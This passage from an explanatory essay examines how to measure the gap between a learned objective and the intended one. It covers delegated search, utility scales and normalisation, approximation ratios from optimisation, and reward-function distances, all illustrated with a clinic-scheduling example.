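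A principal who accepts everything gets at least 1/β of the benchmark, which is the same as the l/u guarantee. She can often do better by refusing options that she likes. In the paper's example, the first-round option is worth 8 to her with probability 0.25 and otherwise 1, and the agent values it at 3 either way. The second-round option is always worth 4 to her, and the agent values it at 16 with probability 0.25 and otherwise at 2. Searching alone, she would expect 5. If she accepts everything, the agent always waits for the second round, where he expects 5.5, and she gets 4. If she refuses the first-round option when it is worth 1 to her and the second-round option when he values it at 16, he expects only 1.5 from waiting. He then proposes the option worth 8 to her when it appears and otherwise waits, which raises her expected utility to 4.25.

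For the general result, the principal sorts the options into clusters by the ratio b/a, with ratios from 1 to 2 in one cluster, 2 to 4 in the next, and so on. She accepts options only from the cluster that serves her best given how the agent will respond. Ratios within a cluster differ by less than a factor of 2, so the agent's selfish search gives her at least half of what her own search of that cluster would. There are on the order of log β clusters, and the best must supply at least an average share, so she gets Ω(1/log β) of the benchmark, meaning at least some constant times 1/log β. With β = 1,024, the paper's construction has 21 clusters and guarantees her 1/42, or 2.4%, compared with 0.1% for accepting everything. With a β as small as the clinic's, accepting everything has the better guarantee.

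The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that the agent does at least as well for himself as a searcher who sees all the options at once, but an agent who decides round by round may do worse. Comparing him instead with the principal's own round-by-round search closes the gap without changing the result.

Braun and colleagues also prove that no acceptance rule can guarantee more than a share of order log log β/log β. To guarantee even the 1/log β share, the principal must see how much the agent values his proposal. If she never learns the agent's utilities, she cannot guarantee more than a share of order 1/β, so accepting everything is about as good as any other rule. A clinic can compute Û for a proposed schedule if Û is a separate reward model, but not if the objective is inside the system that makes the proposals. It must also be able to judge the schedule by U. The scheme is therefore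 useful when the clinic can easily judge a proposal but would struggle to find a good one itself.

The veto also relaxes the requirement about zero. The principal refuses options worthless to her and treats options worthless to the agent as a separate cluster. The guarantee then holds with a β computed only from options that both value.

Additive misalignment can also allow a ratio guarantee if the principal knows the biases. In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) consider an agent who sees all the options at once and whose utility for each action is the principal's plus a known bias. If the utilities are independent, the principal can secure at least a third of the optimum by allowing only actions whose bias is within a threshold. These threshold rules guarantee no constant share if the agent has an outside option that the principal cannot exclude. Bowers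 and colleagues later found an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best menu, with or without the outside option, so the lack of a guarantee was due to the threshold rules.

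## How units and zero points change the answer

The clinic's managers could have scored the plans out of 1,000, or given current practice 0 points and anything worse a negative score. Their preferences would be the same on each scale, but several of the measures described so far would give different results.

### What preferences determine

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how far a person's preferences fix the numbers in a utility function. Their theorem is about preferences among gambles, such as a 50% chance of plan A and a 50% chance of plan D. It assumes four things about the person:

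- Of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
- If Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.
- If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers any gamble that may yield X to the same gamble with Y in its place.

Such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of some function U. We can construct U by assigning 0 to the worst plan and 1 to the best. The value of any other plan is the probability p at which she would exchange it for a gamble that gives the best plan with probability p and the worst plan otherwise. The clinic's managers would exchange C for a 50% chance of A, because C's 60 is the average of A's 100 and the worst plan's 20, and they would exchange B for a 92.5% chance of A. The values of A, B, C and the worst plan are therefore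 1, 0.925, 0.5 and 0.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying them by 80 and adding 20 gives the managers' original points, which describe the same preferences. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) states that preferences determine the function up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces U with aU + b for some positive a and any b. Other changes can change decisions. For example, squaring the points keeps the plans in the same order, but makes a 50–50 gamble between A and D worth 5,200 and C only 3,600. The managers, who were indifferent between the gamble and C, would then prefer the gamble.

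The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* places this result within measurement theory, the study of which changes to a scale preserve its meaningful features. The Mohs scale of hardness records only which minerals scratch which, so any change that keeps their order is allowed. Lengths can be converted from inches to centimetres, but adding 7 to each would change their ratios. For utility, we can change both the unit and the zero point.

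If replacing U with aU + b, or Û with cÛ + d, changes no decision, it should not change the measure of deviation either. The constants a and b may differ from c and d, because the managers and the training process set their scales separately. A ratio of two differences in U, such as (U(x) − U(y))/(U(z) − U(w)), meets this requirement for U, because b cancels within each difference and a cancels in the ratio.

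### One choice on four scales

Suppose the clinic applies the same transformation to U and Û. The system picks B every time.

| Change to U and Û | U of plan A | U of plan B | Regret | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Multiply by 10 | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Add 900 | 1,000 | 994 | 6 | 0.994 |
| Subtract 90 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 |

Regret depends on the unit and the ratio depends on the zero point, so neither passes the test. The guarantee from multiplicative error also depends on the zero point. Adding 900 raises l/u from 86% to over 99% without improving the system. Subtracting 90 makes C and D negative, which removes the guarantee entirely.

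### Changing only the learned values

Suppose we add 50 to the learned values and leave U unchanged. The errors become 46, 54, 51 and 48, so ε rises from 4 to 54 and the bound of 2ε rises from 8 to 108, although the system still picks B.

The spread of the errors, the largest minus the smallest, is 54 − 46 = 8, the same as before. Regret is at most this spread plus δ, the shortfall of the system's pick from the highest learned value. This follows from the earlier split of regret into three differences. Two of them add up to the error at the pick minus the error at the best plan, which is at most the spread, and the third is at most δ.

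Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, calls this spread the oscillation and shows that adding the right constant cuts the largest error to half the oscillation. The oscillation is thus never more than 2ε, and it equals 2ε when the errors are centred on zero, as the clinic's original errors were. The paper studies a planner who acts for a group. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that a planner who never overrides a unanimous preference must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Nascimento proves that if the planner overrides unanimity by at most ε, the planner's utility function is within ε/2 of such a sum.

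The size of ε depends on the unit of the planner's utility, so Nascimento takes the gap between two fixed alternatives as the unit. He also notes that the condition is empty once ε reaches the full spread of the planner's utility. The clinic has a similar ceiling of 80, which is the error spread of a Û that has no information and gives every plan the same score. The actual spread of 8 is a tenth of that.

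Doubling Û changes the errors to 92, 102, 62 and 16. Their spread is 86, which is larger than the spread for the useless Û, even though the system still picks B. We therefore have to match the scales before comparing the errors. For any positive k, kÛ ranks the plans as Û does, so the spread of kÛ − U also bounds the regret of a system that finds the top score. The k that makes this spread smallest gives the tightest bound. For the original Û, k is 0.925 and the bound is 7.85 points. For the doubled Û, k is half as large and the bound is the same. Dividing 7.85 by the range of U, 80 points, gives about 9.8%, and this percentage stays the same under any allowable change to either function. Canonical forms, which are standard versions of reward functions, serve a similar purpose for rewards collected over time.

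These transformations are harmless only if the system chooses by Û alone. Suppose it deducts 3 points from any unfamiliar plan, and B is unfamiliar but A is not. With the original Û, B scores 95 and A scores 96, so the system picks A. Doubling Û before the deduction changes the scores to 193 for B and 192 for A, so it picks B. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change behaviour if the system can end a run early, since longer runs then collect more of the constant. A measure of deviation should change in both cases because the system's decision changes.

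### Ways to fix the scale

The clinic could express value in a natural unit such as money, lives or days of waiting. Outsiders can check a claim that a schedule added forty days of waiting, which they can't do with points. But using a natural unit assumes that value rises in proportion to it. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the value of money does not rise in proportion to the amount. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and it makes sense for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but not for a pauper. A single unit also requires exchange rates for everything else, and whoever sets them can make regret look small. If a late cancer diagnosis counts as 30 days of waiting instead of 3,000, a schedule that causes one may look almost harmless.

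Ratios of scores would be meaningful if the scale had a natural zero. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary, but thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero for temperature. The clinic would need an outcome that everyone agrees is worth nothing, such as closing for the week. If that outcome is worth 0 points, B delivers 94% of what A adds to a closed clinic. But someone who wants a better score can set the zero at a disaster 900 points lower, which raises B's score to 0.994 and even D's to 0.92.

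A third repair measures improvement over current practice:

(U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)) = (94 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.85

This is a ratio of differences, so it stays at 0.85 on all four scales in the table. It also means that the managers would value B exactly as much as a gamble with an 85% chance of A and a 15% chance of no change.

The baseline score relies on current practice being a fair standard and on the best plan clearly improving on it. If current practice were worth 97, B would score −1, because B would be 3 points worse than current practice and A 3 points better. If a clinic let its schedule deteriorate until it was worth 20, B's score would rise to 0.925 without any improvement in the system. Leaving A off the list would raise B's score to 1, while adding an impractical plan worth 200 would lower it to 0.24. Dividing by the range from the worst outcome to the best removes the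 need for a baseline, but the result still depends on which outcomes are on the list.

The last repair divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. The standard deviation of U is 31.9 points, so the regret of 6 points is 0.19 standard deviations. If we take U and Û, subtract each one's own average and divide by its own standard deviation, their units and zero points no longer affect the result, and the error spread is 0.25.

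This assumes that the plans and their weights are a sensible sample. Adding plans to the list can change the regret, measured in standard deviations, without affecting any patient. Adding one plan that wrecks the clinic and is worth −500 points shrinks the regret to 0.03 standard deviations, while adding twenty near-copies of current practice raises it to 0.45.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively prefer this method to other statistical ones. They ask how someone unsure which moral theory is right should weigh theories that each have their own units. An earlier proposal gave every theory the same distance from worst to best option, but the philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that this was arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the distance from the average to the best. Cotton-Barratt and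 colleagues want each theory to have an "equal say", which they formalise in two ways. Equalising the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the only method they can derive from reasonable assumptions in both. That is a good argument when theories or people compete for influence. It is weaker for a learned objective, because the objective is supposed to approximate U and there is no reason to give the two an equal say.

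### When preferences are only nearly consistent

All of this assumes that the managers satisfy the theorem's four conditions, and people often don't. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, discuss an experiment in which most people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so the fourth condition, independence, requires the same preference in both.

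Chambers and Echenique use a standard model of how people judge such gambles and find that the violation is small. Raising the 25% chance to 27% would be enough to reverse the second choice, so the error is about 0.02 in probability.

They then ask how close such a person is to having a proper utility function. Rescaling two utility functions can make the distance between them arbitrarily small or large, so the question has no answer until the scale is fixed. They set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and value each gamble at the chance of the best outcome that the person would accept in exchange for it. For a fully consistent person, a mixture of two gambles is worth the weighted average of their values. If her answers always stay within ε of that average, and she meets a few milder conditions, then some function that obeys the theorem is within (n − 1)ε of her valuation of any gamble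 with n possible outcomes.

If ε is 0.02 for the clinic's managers, the gap for a gamble over all four plans is less than 0.06 of the range, or 4.8 points. A system that perfectly maximised the consistent function could then lose up to 9.6 points by the managers' valuations. The two functions are equal for plans with certain outcomes, so the regret is still 6. With the normalisation, an experimenter can measure ε by asking people about gambles, without using the managers' points. But the figure of 0.02 comes from two pairs of choices, and the theorem requires a limit that holds for all gambles.

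### Should values be normalised at all?

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, reviews why researchers who study voting and the division of goods normalise utilities, usually by making each person's utilities add up to 1. Results then don't depend on anyone's units, and each person has an equal say. Normalising also removes an easy way to cheat. Under a rule that maximises total utility, someone could otherwise get everything by reporting the highest value for every item. Another reason, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that researchers have little hope of proving a reasonable guarantee without normalisation.

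He adds a justification that does not require comparing different people's utilities. If an outcome reaches 80% of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, no achievable alternative can give everyone at least 1.25 times as much utility as that outcome and someone more than 1.25 times as much, because its total would exceed the maximum. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number doesn't affect whether they get 1.25 times as much, so the guarantee holds in people's real units even if nobody knows them. It still depends on where each person's zero is.

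The case against normalising is that dividing by each decision's own range hides how much more some decisions matter than others. At the clinic, 3 points are at stake in each reminder message and 10,000 in the screening programme. Suppose the worst option in each decision is worth nothing. If a system gets 99 reminder messages exactly right and picks the worst screening programme, its average normalised regret is only 1%, even though it has lost 97% of the total value at stake.

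The representation theorem doesn't support this kind of averaging. It allows the same change of unit for all outcomes, but dividing each decision's regret by its own range changes the unit from one decision to the next. That can change what people do. Suppose the expected regret is 0.6 points for a reminder message, which is 20% of its range, and 100 points for the screening programme, which is 1% of its range. A manager with time to review only one would choose the message if she went by the percentages.

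Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "narrow normalising" for giving each decision its own scale, and they show that every narrow statistical method can produce circular advice. Suppose the clinic gives equal weight to waiting times, safety and staff workload. When it compares only two plans, normalising makes the gap between them the same size on each criterion, so the decision becomes a majority vote. If the plans rank, from best to worst, X, Y, Z on waiting times, Y, Z, X on safety and Z, X, Y on workload, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one.

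Their preferred alternative, broad normalising, uses one scale for all the decisions someone might face, but it requires a probability for each of them. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible. Armstrong, who worked with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

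Much of this difficulty comes from combining several theories or people, so a clinic that has already settled on a single U faces less of it. The clinic can use the gap between two named plans as its unit for every decision, as Nascimento does for his planner. The gap between C and D is 40 points, so the reminder message has an expected regret of 0.015 units and the screening programme 2.5. These figures stay the same under any allowable change to U, and the larger loss still has the larger figure. Somebody still has to choose the two plans, and the managers have to score reminder messages and cancer screening on the same scale.

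## Approximation measures from optimisation and how they could be adapted

Researchers in optimisation usually know exactly what they want to maximise, but for many problems, which they call NP-hard, nobody has a fast way to find the best solution. Exact methods can take so long on large cases that people use approximation algorithms, which run quickly and come with a guarantee of how good the result will be. The most common form of that guarantee depends on the zero point, as the clinic's ratio of B to A does, and several researchers have proposed replacements.

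### Approximation ratios and schemes

An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as one particular road map. In the lecture notes collected by Harsha and Charikar (2009), in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms*, an algorithm has an approximation ratio of α if, on every instance, its solution costs at most α times the lowest possible cost. For a problem of maximising value, the solution must be worth at least α times the highest possible value, and α is then at most 1. *Automating the Search for Small Hard Examples to Approximation Algorithms* (2025) writes the ratio for costs as

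α = sup over x of c(x, A(x)) / min over z of c(x, z)

Here x is the instance, A(x) is the algorithm's solution and c(x, z) is the cost of solution z. "Sup" means the least upper bound, so one bad instance can determine the ratio, however rare it is.

Nobody can compute the optimum quickly, but such a ratio can be proved using a lower bound on it. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The shortest network of roads that connects all the cities is easy to find, and it is no longer than the best tour, because removing one road from a tour leaves a connected network. Travelling along every road of the network twice, and skipping cities already visited, gives a tour of at most twice the network's length, as long as direct routes are never longer than detours. That tour is therefore at most twice as long as the best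 one.

An approximation scheme is a family of algorithms that can get as close to the optimum as the user likes, given enough computing time. Suppose the clinic has one free day and ten possible sessions, each with a length and a value in points. Any session fits into the day on its own, and the most valuable is worth 100 points. The clinic rounds each value down to a whole point and then finds the best selection for the rounded values, which a standard method can do quickly because there are few distinct values. Rounding takes less than 1 point off each session, so it takes less than 10 off any selection. The best selection is worth at least 100, so the clinic loses less than 10% of it. Finer rounding reduces the loss but takes longer. For some other problems, the time grows much faster. An approximation scheme may take n^(1/ε) steps for an instance of size n and a relative error of ε, which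 is 10²⁰ steps for 100 items and a 10% error.

The rounded values are a simple analogue of a learned objective Û. The method optimises this slightly wrong objective exactly, and the loss is small because the rounding error is small.

### When a good ratio hides a bad solution

Suppose the clinic has ten rooms, and each room has ten requests for the same day. In each room, one request is for an all-day session that clashes with the other nine, which are short sessions that each overlap with the next. The best schedule keeps the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth short sessions in each room, so the clinic keeps 50 of the 100 requests and cancels 50. A careless scheduler keeps the ten all-day sessions and cancels the other 90 requests.

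The careless schedule has 90 cancellations and the best has 50, a ratio of 1.8, which is respectable for an approximation algorithm. But 10 sessions take place under the careless schedule and 50 under the best, a ratio of 0.2.

In graph theory, the requests are vertices and the clashes are edges between them. The cancelled requests form a vertex cover, a set that contains at least one end of every edge. The kept requests form an independent set, a set with no edges between its vertices. The size of one set is always 100 minus the size of the other, so finding the smallest cover and finding the largest independent set are the same task, scored with a different zero point and the opposite sign.

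Ausiello and Paschos (2005), in *Differential approximation*, show how bad a solution can be and still satisfy a guarantee. A well-known algorithm for vertex cover pairs up clashing requests, using each request at most once, until no more pairs can be made, and then cancels every paired request. Any valid schedule must cancel at least one request from each pair, so the algorithm cancels at most twice as many as necessary. In the clinic's rooms, it might pair the all-day session with the first short one, the second short one with the third, and so on, and cancel all 100 requests. This is the worst possible schedule, but it is within the guaranteed factor of 2. Almost any graph can be paired off completely in this way. For the largest independent set, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum unless P = NP, which would mean that the NP-hard problems discussed here have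 fast exact algorithms.

The travelling salesman problem has the same asymmetry. Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo note in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that fast algorithms achieve a constant ratio for the longest tour but not, in general, for the shortest, although a good method for one is easy to turn into a method for the other.

### Zemel's conditions and the differential ratio

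In *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, Zemel (1981) objected to the usual percentage error and set out conditions for a proper measure. As Gutin and colleagues summarise them, the measure should be smaller for better solutions, 0 for optimal ones, and the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent instances. The approximation ratio fails the last condition, since the careless schedule scores 1.8 in one version of the problem and 0.2 in the other.

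Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial-approximation*, treat two problems as equivalent if their objectives differ only by an affine transformation. According to Ausiello and Paschos, the paper proves that no measure computed only from a solution's value and the optimal value can both rank solutions correctly and stay the same under such transformations. In the clinic example, plan B is worth 94 and the best plan, A, is worth 100. Subtracting 94 from every value and multiplying by 100/6 makes B worth 0 and leaves A worth 100. A measure that uses only these two numbers and stays the same under such transformations must therefore give 94 out of 100 the same score as 0 out of 100. By the same argument, all solutions short of the optimum would get the same score.

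A third number solves the problem. The differential ratio uses the value of the worst feasible solution:

δ = (value of the solution − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

The measure δ is 0 for the worst solution and 1 for the best. If all solutions are equally good, δ is 1 by convention. In the scheduling example, the worst schedule cancels all 100 requests. The careless schedule has a δ of 0.2 whether we count cancellations, (90 − 100)/(50 − 100), or kept sessions, (10 − 0)/(50 − 0).

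For plan B, the differential ratio is (94 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.925. The managers named the same probability when they valued B as a gamble between the best and worst plans. Multiplying all the points by 10 or adding 900 to them leaves the ratio at 0.925. Escoffier and Paschos (2004) explain in *Differential approximation of min sat, max sat and related problems* that this holds generally because an affine change leaves the best and worst solutions unchanged, or swaps them if it also turns maximising into minimising.

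Hassin and Khuller (2001), in *z-Approximations*, call a solution an α z-approximation if its distance from the optimum is at most α times the distance between the optimum and the worst solution. The smallest such α is 1 − δ. For B it is 0.075, the regret of 6 divided by the range of 80. For the travelling salesman problem, their algorithms guarantee an α of 1/3 if distances are the same in both directions and 1/2 if they are not, even when detours can be shorter than direct routes.

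When no value is negative, the differential ratio is the stricter measure for maximisation. The ordinary ratio uses the same formula with 0 in place of the worst value, and B scores 0.94 by it. For minimisation, a good score on one measure implies nothing about the other. Suppose 100 sessions must be scheduled in as few rooms as possible, and clashing sessions cannot share a room. This is a graph colouring problem, and in 2005 the best known algorithm for such problems had a differential ratio of 289/360, or about 0.80. If the sessions need only ten rooms, the algorithm uses at most 27, while the worst schedule uses 100. But under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee staying within a constant multiple of the smallest number of rooms.

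Escoffier and Paschos found the opposite for the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. Algorithms for this problem can guarantee a fixed share of the optimum but, unless P = NP, not a fixed differential ratio. *Optimizing alphabet reduction pairs of arrays* (2024) still uses the differential ratio. It starts from a ratio of 2 − π/2, about 0.43, for conditions on pairs of two-valued variables, and obtains a quarter of that when the variables can take three values.

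### One disaster improves every score

Adding a plan worth −9,900 points to the clinic's list changes the differential ratios, even though nobody would choose that plan and the system still picks B. The range becomes 10,000 points, so B's differential ratio rises to (94 + 9,900)/10,000 = 0.9994. Plan D, which was previously the worst plan and scored 0, now scores 0.992.

This is a serious weakness in a measure for AI systems, because a system with broad access can nearly always do something terrible. For the coding agent that maintains the energy grid, the worst feasible action might be causing a blackout that lasts months. Compared with that, almost any other behaviour looks close to optimal. Asking people about gambles would not help, since the managers would struggle to say whether D is as good as a 0.8% chance of the disaster or a 0.06% chance.

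The worst value also depends on how the feasible set is defined. Suppose the clinic allows a request to be cancelled only if it clashes with one that stays. The careless schedule is still allowed, because every short session clashes with an all-day one. But it is now the worst allowed schedule, so its score falls from 0.2 to 0. The worst schedule is easy to identify here, but Ausiello and Paschos point out that for many problems finding the worst solution is as hard as finding the best. For example, computing a differential ratio for the shortest-tour problem requires the length of the longest tour.

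They also describe a variant that replaces the worst value with an easily computed reference value. For maximisation, the reference value must be below the value of every feasible solution. This makes the calculation practical but widens the range further and raises the scores.

### Comparing with the average, or counting ranks

Another option is to compare with a random solution. Culus and Toulouse (2018), in *How Far From a Worst Solution a Random Solution of a kCSP*, describe two such ratios. The gain ratio, which they credit to Håstad and Venkatesh, divides a solution's improvement over the average value by the largest possible improvement. The clinic's four plans average 68.5 points, so B's gain ratio is (94 − 68.5)/(100 − 68.5) = 0.81, and C's is −0.27. The other ratio divides the average's distance from the worst value by the distance from the worst value to the best, which gives 0.61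 here.

Comparing a solution with the average can show that a good score took no skill. Consider a system of equations, each of which specifies whether the sum of three variables, all 0 or 1, must be odd or even. Changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 satisfies exactly the equations that previously failed. The numbers of equations satisfied by the best and worst solutions therefore add up to the total number of equations, and the average is halfway between them. Picking values at random gives an expected differential ratio of 0.5 and an expected gain ratio of 0. No fast algorithm can guarantee any constant gain ratio above 0 unless P = NP.

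Adding the disastrous plan distorts the gain ratio almost as badly as the differential ratio. With all five plans weighted equally, B scores 0.997 and D scores 0.96. The distortion is smaller if the disaster is one option among many. With 999 ordinary options that average 68.5 points, plus the disaster, B scores 0.86 and D scores −0.93. But somebody has to decide how many near-copies of each ordinary plan to list, and dividing by the standard deviation has the same problem.

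Domination measures use only the ranks of solutions. The domination number is the number of feasible solutions that are no better than the chosen one, counting the chosen one itself, and the domination ratio divides this by the total number of feasible solutions. In an example from Gutin and colleagues, the twelve tours of five cities have lengths 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14, and a greedy algorithm finds the tour of length 7. This tour has a domination number of 8 and a domination ratio of 2/3. Its approximation ratio is 1.75 and its differential ratio is 0.7.

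For the clinic, B's domination ratio is 3/4. Adding the disaster raises it only to 4/5, and raises D's from 1/4 to 2/5. So one extreme option has a limited effect, but for the same reason the measure doesn't reflect how much better one option is than another. If B were worth 61 points instead of 94, its domination ratio would still be 3/4.

A large domination number can also be a weaker guarantee than its size suggests. Gutin and colleagues cite algorithms for the travelling salesman problem that always produce a tour at least as good as (n − 2)!/2 others, where n is the number of cities. With 20 cities, that is about 3.2 million billion tours, but only one nineteenth of all possible tours.

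Berend, Skiena and Twitto (2007), in *Combinatorial Dominance Guarantees for Heuristic Algorithms*, go further and count infeasible solutions as dominated. In one of their examples, a single vertex is joined to all the others, like an all-day session at the clinic that clashes with 99 short ones. The algorithm cancels the 99 short sessions, when cancelling the all-day one would be enough. Its solution still dominates more than half of all possible sets of cancellations, mostly because those sets leave clashes.

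Berend and colleagues regard domination as complementary to the approximation ratio, and their comparison of travelling salesman algorithms supports this. Going twice over the cheapest network that connects all the cities always gives a tour within a factor of 2 of the optimum, but has the worst possible domination guarantee. Repeatedly improving parts of a tour almost always finds a shorter tour than this method in practice. It can end arbitrarily far from the optimum, but it always dominates an exponential number of tours.

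Z-approximation and domination both satisfy the conditions that Gutin and colleagues attribute to Zemel, if domination is measured as 1 minus the domination ratio so that smaller is better. The conditions therefore don't determine how much the size of a loss should count. Ranks can also be hard to compute. For the problem studied in *The Bilinear Assignment Problem* (2016), the average value of all feasible solutions is easy to calculate, but finding the median is NP-hard.

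### Knowing the objective but lacking the time, and the reverse

He, Barman and Naughton (2013), in *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing*, study the kind of software that a hospital in Massachusetts uses to monitor whether doctors clean their hands. When data arrive too quickly, the software has to skip some of its queries. Each query has a weight for its importance, which the paper treats as a known constant. In one example, three queries have weights of 1, 2 and 3, each would find two matches, and the processor has time for only two queries. The best choice is the second and third, worth 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 10.

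Suppose the first query catches the most dangerous lapses and should have had a weight of 10. The software still solves the problem it was given perfectly, with an approximation ratio of 1. But under the intended weights, its choice is the worst of the three, worth 10 compared with 24 for the remaining pair and 26 for the best choice.

An approximation algorithm is given the correct objective but too little computing time to optimise it exactly, whereas a misspecified system may compute well but lack the correct objective. Some published work applies optimisation's measures to the second situation. Braun and colleagues' results on delegated search are approximation ratios in which the loss comes from an agent's different preferences. Skalse and colleagues' range-normalised regret is Hassin and Khuller's α with policies as the solutions. *A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms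 in the Interval Uncertainty Model* (2026) belongs to a neighbouring field, which designs algorithms for problems whose inputs are known only to lie within certain intervals. The adaptations in the rest of this section are illustrations, not published results.

The feasible set becomes the set of options open to the system, such as the schedules it could implement. The optimum and the worst case are the best and worst of these options as measured by U. The instance is harder to translate because it includes U, which is hidden from the system. An approximation algorithm is given the whole graph, but a misspecified system is given only the situation and Û. A guarantee must therefore hold for every U that the designers have not ruled out.

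If the designers have not ruled out any possible U, they have no guarantee of how good the system's plan is. Whichever plan it picks, some possible U assigns 0 to that plan and 1 to every other plan. Under that U, the approximation ratio and the differential ratio are 0, the gain ratio is negative, and the plan dominates only itself. More computing time cannot change this, so the designers need evidence about U.

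| Measure | What the clinic needs besides the chosen plan's value | What it could estimate | What a guarantee would mean for every U not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio | The best value and a meaningful zero | An upper limit on the best value | The system achieves at least this share of the best value |
| Differential ratio, or 1 − α | The best and worst values | An upper limit on the best value, and the value of any known poorer plan | The chosen plan is at least this far along the way from worst to best |
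| Gain ratio | The best value and a weight for each plan | The average value of a random sample, and an upper limit on the best value | The system achieves at least this share of the possible improvement over a random choice |
| Domination ratio | A ranking of the plans (but no values) | Comparisons with a random sample | The chosen plan is at least as good as this share of the plans |

Suppose the clinic knows the learned values and that each is within 4 points of the intended one. The least favourable U for the system's choice makes A worth 100, B worth 94 and D worth 22, which gives B a differential ratio of (94 − 22)/(100 − 22) = 0.923. The clinic can therefore guarantee a ratio of at least 0.923 without knowing any intended value exactly. The true ratio is 0.925. As always with additive error, the difficulty is knowing that no error exceeds 4.

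A second construction avoids having to match the scales of U and Û. It rescales each function so that the worst plan by that function scores 0 and the best scores 1. The rescaled U is then the differential ratio. If the rescaled Û never exceeds the rescaled U by more than η, a plan that scores s on the rescaled Û has a differential ratio of at least s − η. For the clinic, η is 0.075. The system picks the plan with s = 1, so the guaranteed ratio is 0.925, which is also the true ratio. If the system had stopped its search at plan C, s would be about 0.54 and the guaranteed ratio about 0.46, compared with a true ratio of 0.5. The bound therefore covers both an imperfect search and a wrong objective. But measuring η requires knowing the best and worst plans by U, which the clinic presumably doesn't.

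The travelling salesman proof suggests a way to bound the approximation ratio without knowing the best plan. The managers might agree that no schedule could be worth more than 110 points, even with unlimited staff. If they score B at 94, its approximation ratio is at least 94/110, or 85%. For the differential ratio, any plan worse than B can stand in for the worst one, because the true worst plan is worth no more than the stand-in and a lower worst value can only raise B's ratio. The differential ratio is at least (94 − 20)/(110 − 20) = 0.82 with D as the stand-in, and at least (94 − 60)/(110 − 60) = 0.68 with current practice as the stand-in.

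The improvement over current practice is therefore a cautious estimate of the differential ratio, as long as the system improves on that practice. This estimate is also more useful than the true ratio when disasters are possible. Adding the plan worth −9,900 raises B's true differential ratio to 0.9994 but leaves the estimate at 0.68.

The domination ratio is the easiest to estimate, because managers only have to compare schedules. Suppose they compare the system's schedule with 300 schedules drawn at random and never prefer the random one. If more than 1% of all schedules were better, the chance of this result would be below 5%, so the clinic can be fairly confident of a domination ratio of at least 99%. This ratio may be easy to reach, since a random schedule could leave half the rooms empty. The test also does not measure how much better the remaining 1% might be.

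Each of these estimates concerns one decision in one week, while an approximation ratio covers every instance. Computer scientists can prove that kind of guarantee because the objective is a formula they can reason about. They can also search for the instances on which an algorithm does worst, as *Automating the Search for Small Hard Examples to Approximation Algorithms* does. To find the weeks in which its system performs worst, a clinic would need the managers to judge the schedules for each week it considered.

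The closest equivalent of an approximation scheme would reduce the error by collecting more ratings instead of using more computing time. If managers' ratings vary randomly around U, four times as many ratings would roughly halve the typical error in their average. But more ratings would not correct for a factor that all the managers overlook, and no one could tell from the ratings how large the resulting error is. In the room-booking example above, the clinic caused the error itself by rounding, so it knew how large the error was and could reduce it.

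## Distances between reward functions that bound the loss

The measures so far assign a single value to each plan. A system that acts step by step usually learns a reward for each step instead. Very different step rewards can rank all policies in the same order, so subtracting one reward function from another can be a very misleading way to compare them.

Suppose the clinic's system also handles new patients. It can treat a patient at once or order a test, then treat them or send them home the next day. The rewards below are invented, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Models X and Y are learned reward functions.

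| | Intended | Shaped copy | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: treat at once | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward: order a test | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward: treat after the test | 14 | −86 | 13 | 7 |
| Reward: send home after the test | 6 | −94 | 7 | 13 |
| Return: test, then treat | 12.6 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Return: test, then send home | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Return: treat at once | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
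| Largest difference from an intended reward | 0 | 100 | 2 | 7 |

The shaped copy differs from the intended reward by up to 100 points per step, but it gives every policy the intended return. Model Y differs by at most 7, but a system that optimises it sends tested patients home. That policy's intended return is 5.4 instead of 12.6, a loss of 75% of the range between the worst and best policies.

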